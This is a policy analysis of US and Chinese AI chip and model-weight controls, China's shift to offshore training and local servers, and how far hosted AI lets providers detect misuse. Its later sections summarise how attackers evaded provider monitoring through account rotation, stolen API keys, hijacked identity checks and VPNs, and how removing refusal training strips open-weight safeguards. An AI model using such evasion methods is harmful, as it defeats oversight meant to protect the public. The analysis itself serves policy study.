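The US government has tried once to license model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS would normally have refused applications to export to users headquartered outside the United States and 17 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

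The control did not cover published open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release would have extended the exemption to more closed models.

The weight control would have had almost no effect on home users, who cannot get closed weights. It restricted where companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could keep copies of their models, and so where they could run a hosted service. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control.

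### Proposals on open weights and Chinese models

The current debate began in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the leading American ones. Reports followed that some US officials wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Seventy-seven organizations signed a letter on July 24 defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The signers included the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, but Anthropic did not.

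The letter says that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data without depending on one provider. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents startups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that restrictions would guarantee that developers build the next generation of software on foreign models.

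People who want more scrutiny mainly point out that nobody can withdraw published weights. Amodei made this point in a July post for Anthropic, where he also wrote that the company had never sought a ban and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the likely misusers are not legitimate American businesses.

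The House committees offer evidence that the danger is no longer remote. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

Skeptics suspect the motives of the closed developers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but expects restrictions to favor large AI companies and to fail against sophisticated attackers.

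No general ban has followed. In October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government was relying on technical defenses, limits on its own purchasing and support for American competitors. In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

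Some measures would increase the supply of open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The chairmen of two House committees want to give American open-weight developers access to national computing resources. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, would go much further and require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Publishing the weights of the largest models would mainly benefit third-party hosts.

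| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a US home user could still run |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of capable models before release | Proposal; voluntary testing exists | Every model already public, plus new ones that pass or fall below the threshold |
| Ban on publishing the most capable weights | Proposal by researchers | Every model already public, plus new foreign ones |
| Ban on American companies' use of Chinese models | Reportedly discussed in July, not adopted | Everything |
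| Disclosure of companies' use of Chinese models | Under discussion | Everything |
| Limits by Beijing on overseas access to its best models | Reportedly considered | Every model already public, plus new ones from other countries |
| Duty to publish the weights of every public model | Essay | More than now |

### Whether weight limits would move more use than chip limits

For individuals the answer is probably yes, because people replace their models much more often than their machines. New models made the 128 GB laptop described earlier much more capable between October 2025 and May 2026. Its owner would have missed that whole gain if every developer had stopped publishing weights that October, but none of it if shops had stopped selling laptops. A limit on weights would also affect home users in the US, who aren't covered by any chip rule in force.

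Nobody can recall published weights, which would considerably slow the shift to hosted services. Existing local models would keep working as well as they do now. Someone who uses one to sort email or draft letters might never need another, but a clinic that keeps patient records on the premises would have to manage with an aging model. People who run coding agents would be affected first, as hosted models drew further ahead.

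Opponents use this fact to argue that a ban on existing models would be futile, while Amodei uses it to argue for testing new ones before anyone can copy them. The arguments are compatible because they concern different models.

A more serious weakness is that American law reaches only some of the publishers. It could bind American developers, hosts and download sites, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an individual could download one from a site abroad. The model would then be hard to trace because, as the House committees point out, users can adapt and rename it.

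If only American developers had to pass a test, home users would run more Chinese models and few would switch to a hosted service. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on biological risks.

Decisions in China could also shrink the supply of open weights. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the small Brazilian firm and the American gamer would both have fewer models to choose from, whatever Congress did.

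Limits on model weights would probably move mostly traffic that already runs in data centers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, the three models that processed the most tokens in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to the Taiwanese news report *美議員籲推平價AI工具 抗衡中國開源技術擴張* (何, 2026). People who use open-weight models through a third-party host would lose access to new ones and turn to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They would still be using hosted AI, but would depend on a few companies that can each refuse to serve them.

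Some users would instead keep a local copy of a model. Amodei's June essay proposes letting the government reverse a release, but this would work only for hosted models. Masnick recounts that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for a time in 2026 because of government concerns. An interruption like that gives heavy users a reason to have a second model that nobody else can turn off.

The company headquartered in China would lose the least from an American limit on weights, because Chinese developers publish many of the best open models and American developers of closed models already refuse to serve it. Any limits Beijing placed on overseas access would not affect the company's offices in China, so chips would still be its main constraint.

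## Testing the prediction against China's experience

China is the closest thing to a test of the prediction, because American rules have limited its access to AI chips since October 2022. If such limits push AI use off local machines, Chinese organizations should own fewer servers, rent more computing power and rely more on hosted services than they would have without the limits.

Chinese developers did rent far more computing power, moving much of their most advanced training to data centers in Southeast Asia, where they kept control of their models. But finished models still ran mostly inside China, and in 2025 government offices and state companies bought thousands of servers to run them on their own premises.

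China's experience has no comparison group. AI use grew everywhere in these years, and Beijing had its own reasons to keep foreign chips out. Particular buyers' reasons for their choices are therefore better evidence than a rise or fall in Chinese totals.

### Training on chips in other countries

Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. In December 2025 Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Chinese companies could legally have rented chips in the United States too, but Tan thinks they preferred other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on US soil.

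One of the largest projects is ByteDance's in Malaysia. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put it at about 36,000 B200 chips, supplied through Aolani Cloud at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is over a hundred times the computing power that requires a license under the November 2026 rule.

Other firms bought chips abroad through foreign subsidiaries during the year when exporters were unsure whether such sales needed a license. They may have bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way, according to a single unnamed supply-chain source cited in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). These companies own their hardware, but their engineers in China use it over the internet.

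ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed count of China's computing power, estimating a total equal to about 2.8 million H100s. It converts each chip to H100 equivalents by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

| Where the computing power comes from | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
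| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

The remote figure is very rough because it comes from a simulation that includes a guess at undiscovered access. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute puts computing power rented abroad at 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and 32 percent in 2027. Two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia.

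Counting chips by arithmetic speed also understates what China can do with the ones it has at home. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, it arguably runs trained models better than an H100 does. If each of the roughly 1.5 million H20s sold in China counted as one H100, the remote share would fall from 36 percent to about 25 percent.

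The House select committee found that Chinese firms train their most advanced models offshore on American chips and use domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. ChinaTalk doubts that remote chips suit large-scale training, because of the delay in reaching them. The reports on Alibaba and ByteDance suggest otherwise, and the chips in a training run need fast links to each other, not to the engineers who start it. A commenter on the ChinaTalk article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Those limits would also tend to keep services for Chinese users on servers in China.

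So the prediction is only half right about these companies. They moved to rented compute rather than hosted services, mostly to train models, which home users and small offices rarely do.

Remote access also turned out to depend on the United States tolerating it. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Chinese firms tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington could act. After the rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

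Some sellers have since gone further than the rule and now refuse to supply chips to cloud companies that will rent any of the capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Rental prices for the B300 fell about 7 percent in a month. If the rule holds, a Chinese developer cannot replace the lost chips with someone else's hosted model, because a hosted model does not let it train its own.

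### Servers with DeepSeek preinstalled

The clearest movement toward local inference began in early 2025, after DeepSeek published its R1 model. Chinese manufacturers sold "all-in-one machines", servers with a DeepSeek model already installed that buyers kept on their own premises. By early March, a Chinese think tank had counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek, according to *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

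Zhao (2025), translated by Ding in *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*, reports that some leading vendors had sales of close to 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the first half of the year, and that some manufacturers still sold at least 1,000 machines a month in May. The price of one vendor's machine with H20 chips rose from 1.3 million yuan to about 1.5 million ($180,000 to $210,000) in two months. According to Liang, in *China's AI appliance chaos*, more than 100 DeepSeek-branded systems were on sale that spring, and the most expensive cost 100 times as much as the cheapest.

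The boom was short. Zhao reports that from April, daily inquiries to vendors fell from hundreds to a little over ten. Budgets shrank to between 200,000 and 400,000 yuan, enough for a smaller model, and only one leading vendor could cite repeat orders, for two machines. One dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines knew of only one buyer who used one properly. That buyer, a trading company with hundreds of stores, ran its own customer-service model on an H20, which let one employee manage four or five stores instead of one or two.

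Sales figures for these servers are therefore a poor measure of how much AI people ran on them. They are still evidence against the prediction, because organizations in a country short of AI chips bought hardware when they could have used a hosted service.

Their motives had little to do with export controls. MNI, a financial news service, reported in February 2025 that state companies wanted to connect DeepSeek to their own processes and keep internal data from leaking. The military also bought DeepSeek tools, mostly from private companies, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Ding adds that many Chinese customers dislike paying for software as a service, and that officials wanted to show they had adopted AI. Washington blocked sales of the H20 in the same month that inquiries fell away, which makes the cause harder to identify,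 but the vendors complained of a lack of customers, not chips.

Some public offices have since moved toward shared systems. Shenzhen had already begun serving R1 to all its city agencies from a government cloud in February 2025, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). That October, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) urged lower-level governments to use the same systems as the levels above them. This is a shift from many small servers to a few large ones, but a Chinese policy against haphazard adoption caused it.

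### Smuggled chips, rebuilt gaming cards and Huawei

Smuggling kept American chips in Chinese server rooms. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk's own simulation gives a median equivalent to 312,000 H100s. Reports that Supermicro executives had allegedly schemed to supply Chinese buyers with $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised that median by 30 percent, from 240,000.

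The House select committee describes how such schemes work. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals who had allegedly used a front company, ALX Solutions, to send at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, rather than the stated buyers, paid for the shipments. Smuggled chips are expensive when supply tightens. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a black-market rack of B300s cost up to $2.8 million in November 2026.

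Rebuilt gaming cards are much closer to what an individual or a small office might use. Chinese workshops take the processor from an RTX 4090 and mount it on a new circuit board with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. With the same allowances for cache and software as before, such a card holds a model of about 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, compared with about 27 billion for an ordinary 4090. It could run the larger model at roughly 26 tokens a second at most.

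The larger cut-down DeepSeek models that offices were buying on preinstalled servers also had 70 billion parameters. US rules cover the 4090 because of its arithmetic speed, and the workshops add the memory it lacks for running models. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the modified cards, so it is hard to say whether they are a significant source of computing power. Either way, their buyers responded to a shortage of data center chips by turning to upgraded local hardware.

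Chinese-made chips have replaced more of the missing supply. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers have acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C since early 2024, but US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

Part of the difference probably comes from silicon made in Taiwan. The House select committee reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. A 910B uses one such piece and a 910C uses two, so the chips in ChinaTalk's totals would need about 1.9 million pieces.

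Huawei's chips also reached the market for local servers. Some leading vendors told Zhao they would sell thousands of machines with Ascend 910B cards in 2025, up from perhaps only dozens the year before. The chips are still weaker than Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

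### Hosts that ran out of chips

The prediction depends on hosted services having enough computing capacity for the people who lose their hardware. In China, chip controls apply to the hosts as well.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but may have made it harder to deploy them at scale. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. A senior executive at Tencent's cloud business suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting supply or raising costs.

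A more dramatic case followed in July 2026, when two days of demand for Kimi K3 brought Moonshot close to its capacity limit. On July 19 it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. The company said it would reserve its computing power for existing subscribers and gradually reopen places as it added capacity (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects the pause to China's difficulties with AI chips.

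Few of the people Moonshot turned away could have run the model themselves. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, almost three times the memory of the largest Mac Studio. Most people could realistically only wait, find another host or use a different model.

Export controls are not the only possible cause. OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its paid ChatGPT plan in November 2023, even though no export rule kept it from buying chips. Chinese companies also have less money to spend than American ones. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to the House select committee in April 2026, blamed both the controls and limited capital. He noted that Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

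Up to 80 percent of Chinese chips may also sit idle, partly because state-owned companies have run their data centers badly, according to media reports cited by AI Frontiers. ChinaTalk assumes in a companion estimate that 10 to 30 percent of all installed chips are working at any given moment, compared with 40 to 70 percent of those that serve models. The shortage therefore seems to be worst at the companies whose models people want to use.

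The controls also limited Chinese hosting abroad, though less than AI Frontiers suggested in July 2025. It had found only one announced deal to install Chinese AI chips in another country, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement. Chinese companies have since expanded abroad with Nvidia chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of operating data center capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is linked to China, or up to 63 percent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

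The November rule puts that expansion at risk, and Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect some of its data center plans. A customer in Brazil could then have fewer Chinese hosted services to choose from.

### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Scarce chips may be one reason that Chinese developers give their models away. A lab that cannot serve everyone who wants its model can publish the weights, let hosts elsewhere pay for the computing, and still gain users and a reputation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

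The explanation has weaknesses. Meta published its Llama weights when it had no shortage of chips. Liang has described open publication as a matter of culture and a way to attract talent. Alibaba has a commercial motive to publish weights that bring users to its hosted service. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects developers who build on its Qwen models to run them on Alibaba's own cloud, as Fortune (2025) reported. In earlier generations, Alibaba also kept its largest Qwen models closed and published smaller ones, although the largest cost the most to serve.

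Winning users abroad is probably a stronger reason. A foreign company that would never send its data to a Chinese server can still run a Chinese model on its own hardware. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* argues that export controls may have sped up the spread of Chinese models in markets where cost and local deployment matter most. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, warned that limits on chips could increase open-source development, with China as the leader. Neither measures how much the controls contributed.

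There is stronger evidence that chip shortages have affected how models are designed. The House select committee says that developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot responded by focusing on lightweight models that need less computing power. Mixture-of-experts designs let hosts use fewer chips and also help people who run models on laptops. However, American developers use the same designs, and Moonshot's K3 is too big for any home machine.

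On balance, controls on China have probably increased what people elsewhere can run at home, but only modestly. The labs had other reasons to publish their models, and having less computing power also leads to later or weaker models, as Tencent now expects for its own.

Chinese labs' releases over the next year should help distinguish between the explanations. If the labs publish weights because they cannot serve everyone, they should publish more now that the November rule has cut their access to chips. If they publish to attract cloud customers abroad, they should publish less, because they will have fewer foreign data centers from which to serve those customers. The open-weight release of K3 also helped bring about the rule. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS began to review how Chinese firms rent chips overseas after K3 drew attention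 to the practice.

### What Beijing's own rules explain

Until 2025, American rules were the main influence on which chips Chinese firms bought, and the firms kept buying whatever was legal. According to ChinaTalk's figures, about 86 percent of the computing power that China bought legally from foreign chipmakers arrived after the first controls, in chips designed to comply with them. According to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly spent about $16 billion on H20s in the first three months of 2025, even though Chinese officials had allegedly advised companies to stop buying them.

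Beijing's pressure increased after that. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US limits, so US rules do not explain the lost sales.

In 2026 both governments affected the supply of H200s. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January policy could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips the country could make that year. Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the total could reportedly exceed 400,000. ChinaTalk did not count these orders because they seemed stalled in the regulatory process, and in November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

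American controls best explain why Chinese companies trained models abroad, because they kept chips like the B200 out of China and the companies paid billions of dollars to use them elsewhere. Both American controls and Beijing's own policy pushed companies toward Huawei, and their effects are hard to separate. Beijing would have promoted domestic chips anyway, but Tencent's Lau expects the new American limits to leave Chinese companies no alternative in the long run. Neither government's chip policy does much to explain why a city office bought a DeepSeek server and left it idle.

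### How far the case applies to consumers elsewhere

The evidence from China comes mostly from large companies and public bodies. Chinese home users could still buy most gaming cards, Nvidia's reduced version of the RTX 5090 and high-memory laptops. There is little evidence about how many of these users changed the way they use AI, so the case cannot show directly how a chip control would affect consumers, even in China.

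The small Brazilian firm's position also differs from that of Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic accept customers in Brazil but not companies headquartered in China, and no government is pressing the Brazilian firm to buy domestic chips. It also cannot commission a data center abroad, as ByteDance did. Because Brazilian firms have easier access to hosted services and fewer alternatives, those that cannot get chips would probably turn to hosted services more often than Chinese firms did.

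The preinstalled servers suggest one exception, since organizations that want to keep data on their premises may buy a server even when it is poor value. A Brazilian firm with the same concern would probably look for a weaker machine that needs no license before sending its data to a host.

The effects on other countries are easier to see. When Moonshot closed subscriptions, new customers in São Paulo had to wait just like those in Shanghai, unless another company hosted the model. Americans with gaming PCs lost nothing from the controls on China and may have gained, since some of the best models that fit on a gaming card, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, come from Chinese developers.

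## Assessing the effect on oversight and misuse

The main safety argument for hosted AI is that a company running a model can watch what its customers do with it and stop misuse. A control that pushed people off their own machines could reduce misuse. The reduction would depend on which services people moved to and whether malicious users moved too. The Chinese firms that rented chips abroad, for example, became visible to a cloud company, but cloud companies do not normally read prompts.

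### What each company can see and stop

If somebody asks a closed model to help break into a company's network, its developer has several chances to intervene. The developer has usually trained the model to refuse such requests, and it can run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic now blocks some activity, such as ransomware development, in real time on its most capable models. Security professionals whose lawful work resembles an attack go through a verification program.

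Investigators can also review an account's history, link it to other accounts and close them all. Governments can sometimes get the same records. Anthropic received two requests for the content of customers' conversations in the second half of 2025 and supplied data both times.

A third-party host processes the same text and could make the same checks. It has less reason to, because a customer it refuses can go to a competitor. There is little public evidence on how much hosts check.

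A cloud company's account, payment and usage records on people who rent chips rarely distinguish an attacker from other customers. One criminal described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used ten rented Amazon machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. In Amazon's records, that would look much like a security firm's research.

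Nobody monitors a model running on a home machine, so the only checks happen earlier, when a shop sells the graphics card and a website provides the weights.

### The case for the cloud as a point of control

*The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made an early case for controlling AI through remote access. It argued that chip controls stopped Chinese buyers with harmless commercial uses, while determined buyers could still smuggle chips or rent them. It also argued that the controls risked weakening American chipmakers, whose dominance gives Washington its influence over AI hardware.

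The cloud is appealing because a provider can close an account the same day, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip it has shipped.

Moving chips into the cloud does nothing about open-source models, which CNAS itself listed among the leaks. The ability to revoke access also helps only if the cloud company learns of the misuse, which is hard on rented compute. The argument therefore makes a much stronger case for hosted services than for rented chips. Washington has since moved in the opposite direction on rented chips and now restricts large-scale remote access for Chinese companies.

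### What monitoring has caught

The two largest American developers of closed models publish figures on misuse. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and the study by Guru and colleagues.

| What the company counted | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts Anthropic banned for any violation | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |
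| Appeals against those bans | January to June 2026 | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded |
| Anthropic's reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material | January to June 2026 | 15,079 |
| Banned accounts that Anthropic studied for malicious hacking | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 |
| Networks OpenAI disrupted and reported | February 2024 to October 2025 | Over 40 |

The 11.4 million bans cover every kind of violation, including use from a country Anthropic does not serve, so most of them are probably unrelated to serious crime. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. The eightfold rise could be due to more misuse, more users or better detection, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

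The 832 accounts are more informative. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic knew enough about each account to classify the techniques it used. About two-thirds, 560, used Claude to develop malware. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

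Anthropic's September report describes individual operations between December 2025 and August 2026:

- a group in China's Hunan province, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organizations and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency;
- one French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organizations, and got inside at least 14;
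- a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites.

Anthropic closed the accounts in each case, but often late. The activist had already broken into 14 organizations. Monitoring worked best against the fake news sites, which lost their supplier of articles before they had built a real audience. Anthropic says it can see such campaigns while people are preparing them, but not once they go live. It also depends on tips from others. OpenAI likewise began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

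The same cases show how people get around monitoring. A Bangladeshi producer of fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys for a month. These codes identify a paying customer's software, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. One Russian-speaking group set up fake verification pages that passed victims through a real identity check and captured the approved session. Anyone who can do this could get past a know-your-customer rule.

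Blocking whole countries has mixed results. Anthropic bars users in Iran, but people working for three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies gained access through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, and Anthropic then learned a good deal about their plans. A perfect block would have kept them from using the model, but Anthropic would not have learned about those plans. The same trade-off applies to the company headquartered in China. If it obeys the American developers' terms and uses a Chinese host, no American company sees what it does.

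These reports count only the misuse that the companies detected, and nobody knows how much they missed. Both companies also sell hosted access, so they have a commercial reason to show that it is safer.

### Misuse of local and open-weight models

The best-documented case of misuse on local models is known through a hosted service. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

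The user's other documents described hundreds of staff and systematic use of locally deployed models, and one mentioned trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the company could not confirm this.

The case supports both sides. The refusal did not stop the campaign, and a control that pushed ordinary users to hosted services would not have stopped it either. But OpenAI learned about the local models only because their user came back to ChatGPT for editing. The campaign achieved little. Most of its posts got no response, and OpenAI found no meme on the art site Pixiv with more than 108 views.

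People who could use open-weight models sometimes use hosted services instead. In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups, probably Chinese, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and generate posts against American data centers and tariffs. They could have written the same posts with a Chinese model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says the company cannot tell why they didn't. It seems likely that they chose ChatGPT for its convenience or quality. If so, a better hosted product attracts some malicious users to a service where the provider can see what they do, even without chip or compute controls.

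Evidence of criminal hacking with open-weight models is mostly indirect. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (also called Zhipu). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site offered more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. In October it took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left others up. The forum discussions and the number of models on offer don't show how many attacks followed, and some people want an unrestricted model for lawful reasons.

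Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in the autumn that the danger had been overstated. A month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought releasing the weights of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April, would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime rather than transformed them.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view of those risks but says he is nervous about it. He correctly adds that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but AI agents now carry out many of the other steps too.

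### Safeguards after the weights are public

Tests of recent open-weight models consistently show that their safeguards do little to stop someone who has the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the tests, and that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's refusal training.

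The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in an Anthropic test after researchers removed its restrictions.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, gave GLM-5.2 a more mixed review. The model helped develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, so developers can make some difference to this. Resistance to manipulation matters most on a third-party host, where the customer cannot alter the model.

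### How long monitoring covers a new danger

When a closed model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, everyone who uses that ability has to go through a company that can monitor them and refuse requests, until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, was six to seven months behind closed models, a somewhat longer lag than the four months for general ability.

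AISI found that the open models it tested in July lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network it got about as far as a model from November. Since Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models, their figures do not show whether the gap is still closing.

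AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April. In August, Z.ai gave a few security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By September the weights were public, and the American developer whose finding the House committees cite had judged GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos Preview. If that judgment is right, defenders had about five months to prepare.

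Half a year is useful if defenders use it to fix software. It isn't long for hospitals or utilities that update their systems slowly, and a fix can help attackers because open-source projects often publish it before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

The window could lengthen. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview, and CNAS reports that Beijing has drafted export controls that could limit the release of open weights.

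The figure also applies to the strongest open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Models that fit on a gaming PC trail the best models by ten to twelve months in general ability, so they probably trail by a year or more in hacking. During that first year, anyone misusing the strongest open-weight models will mostly need a third-party host or rented chips, so checks on companies that provide these services would reach more of the new danger than a limit on home hardware would.

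### Who would move

Malicious users are less likely than lawful ones to accept a monitored service, and a simple calculation shows how much that matters. All the inputs here are assumptions, chosen for illustration:

- 100,000 people run models locally, and 1 percent of them (1,000) are malicious;
- a control moves half of the lawful users to a closed developer's service, but only a tenth of the malicious ones;
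- the developer catches half of the malicious users it can see and wrongly flags one lawful user in a thousand.

Half of 99,000 lawful users is 49,500, and a tenth of 1,000 malicious users is 100:

*lawful users newly watched per malicious user newly watched = 49,500 ÷ 100 = 495*

The developer catches 50 malicious users and wrongly flags about 50 other people. It still cannot see nine-tenths of the malicious users. Of the 50,400 people who now use AI locally, 1.8 percent are malicious, nearly twice the previous share.

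| Assumptions | Lawful users newly watched | Malicious users newly watched | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% malicious; half of lawful and a tenth of malicious users move | 49,500 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% malicious; same shares move | 49,950 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 1% malicious; half of both groups move | 49,500 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
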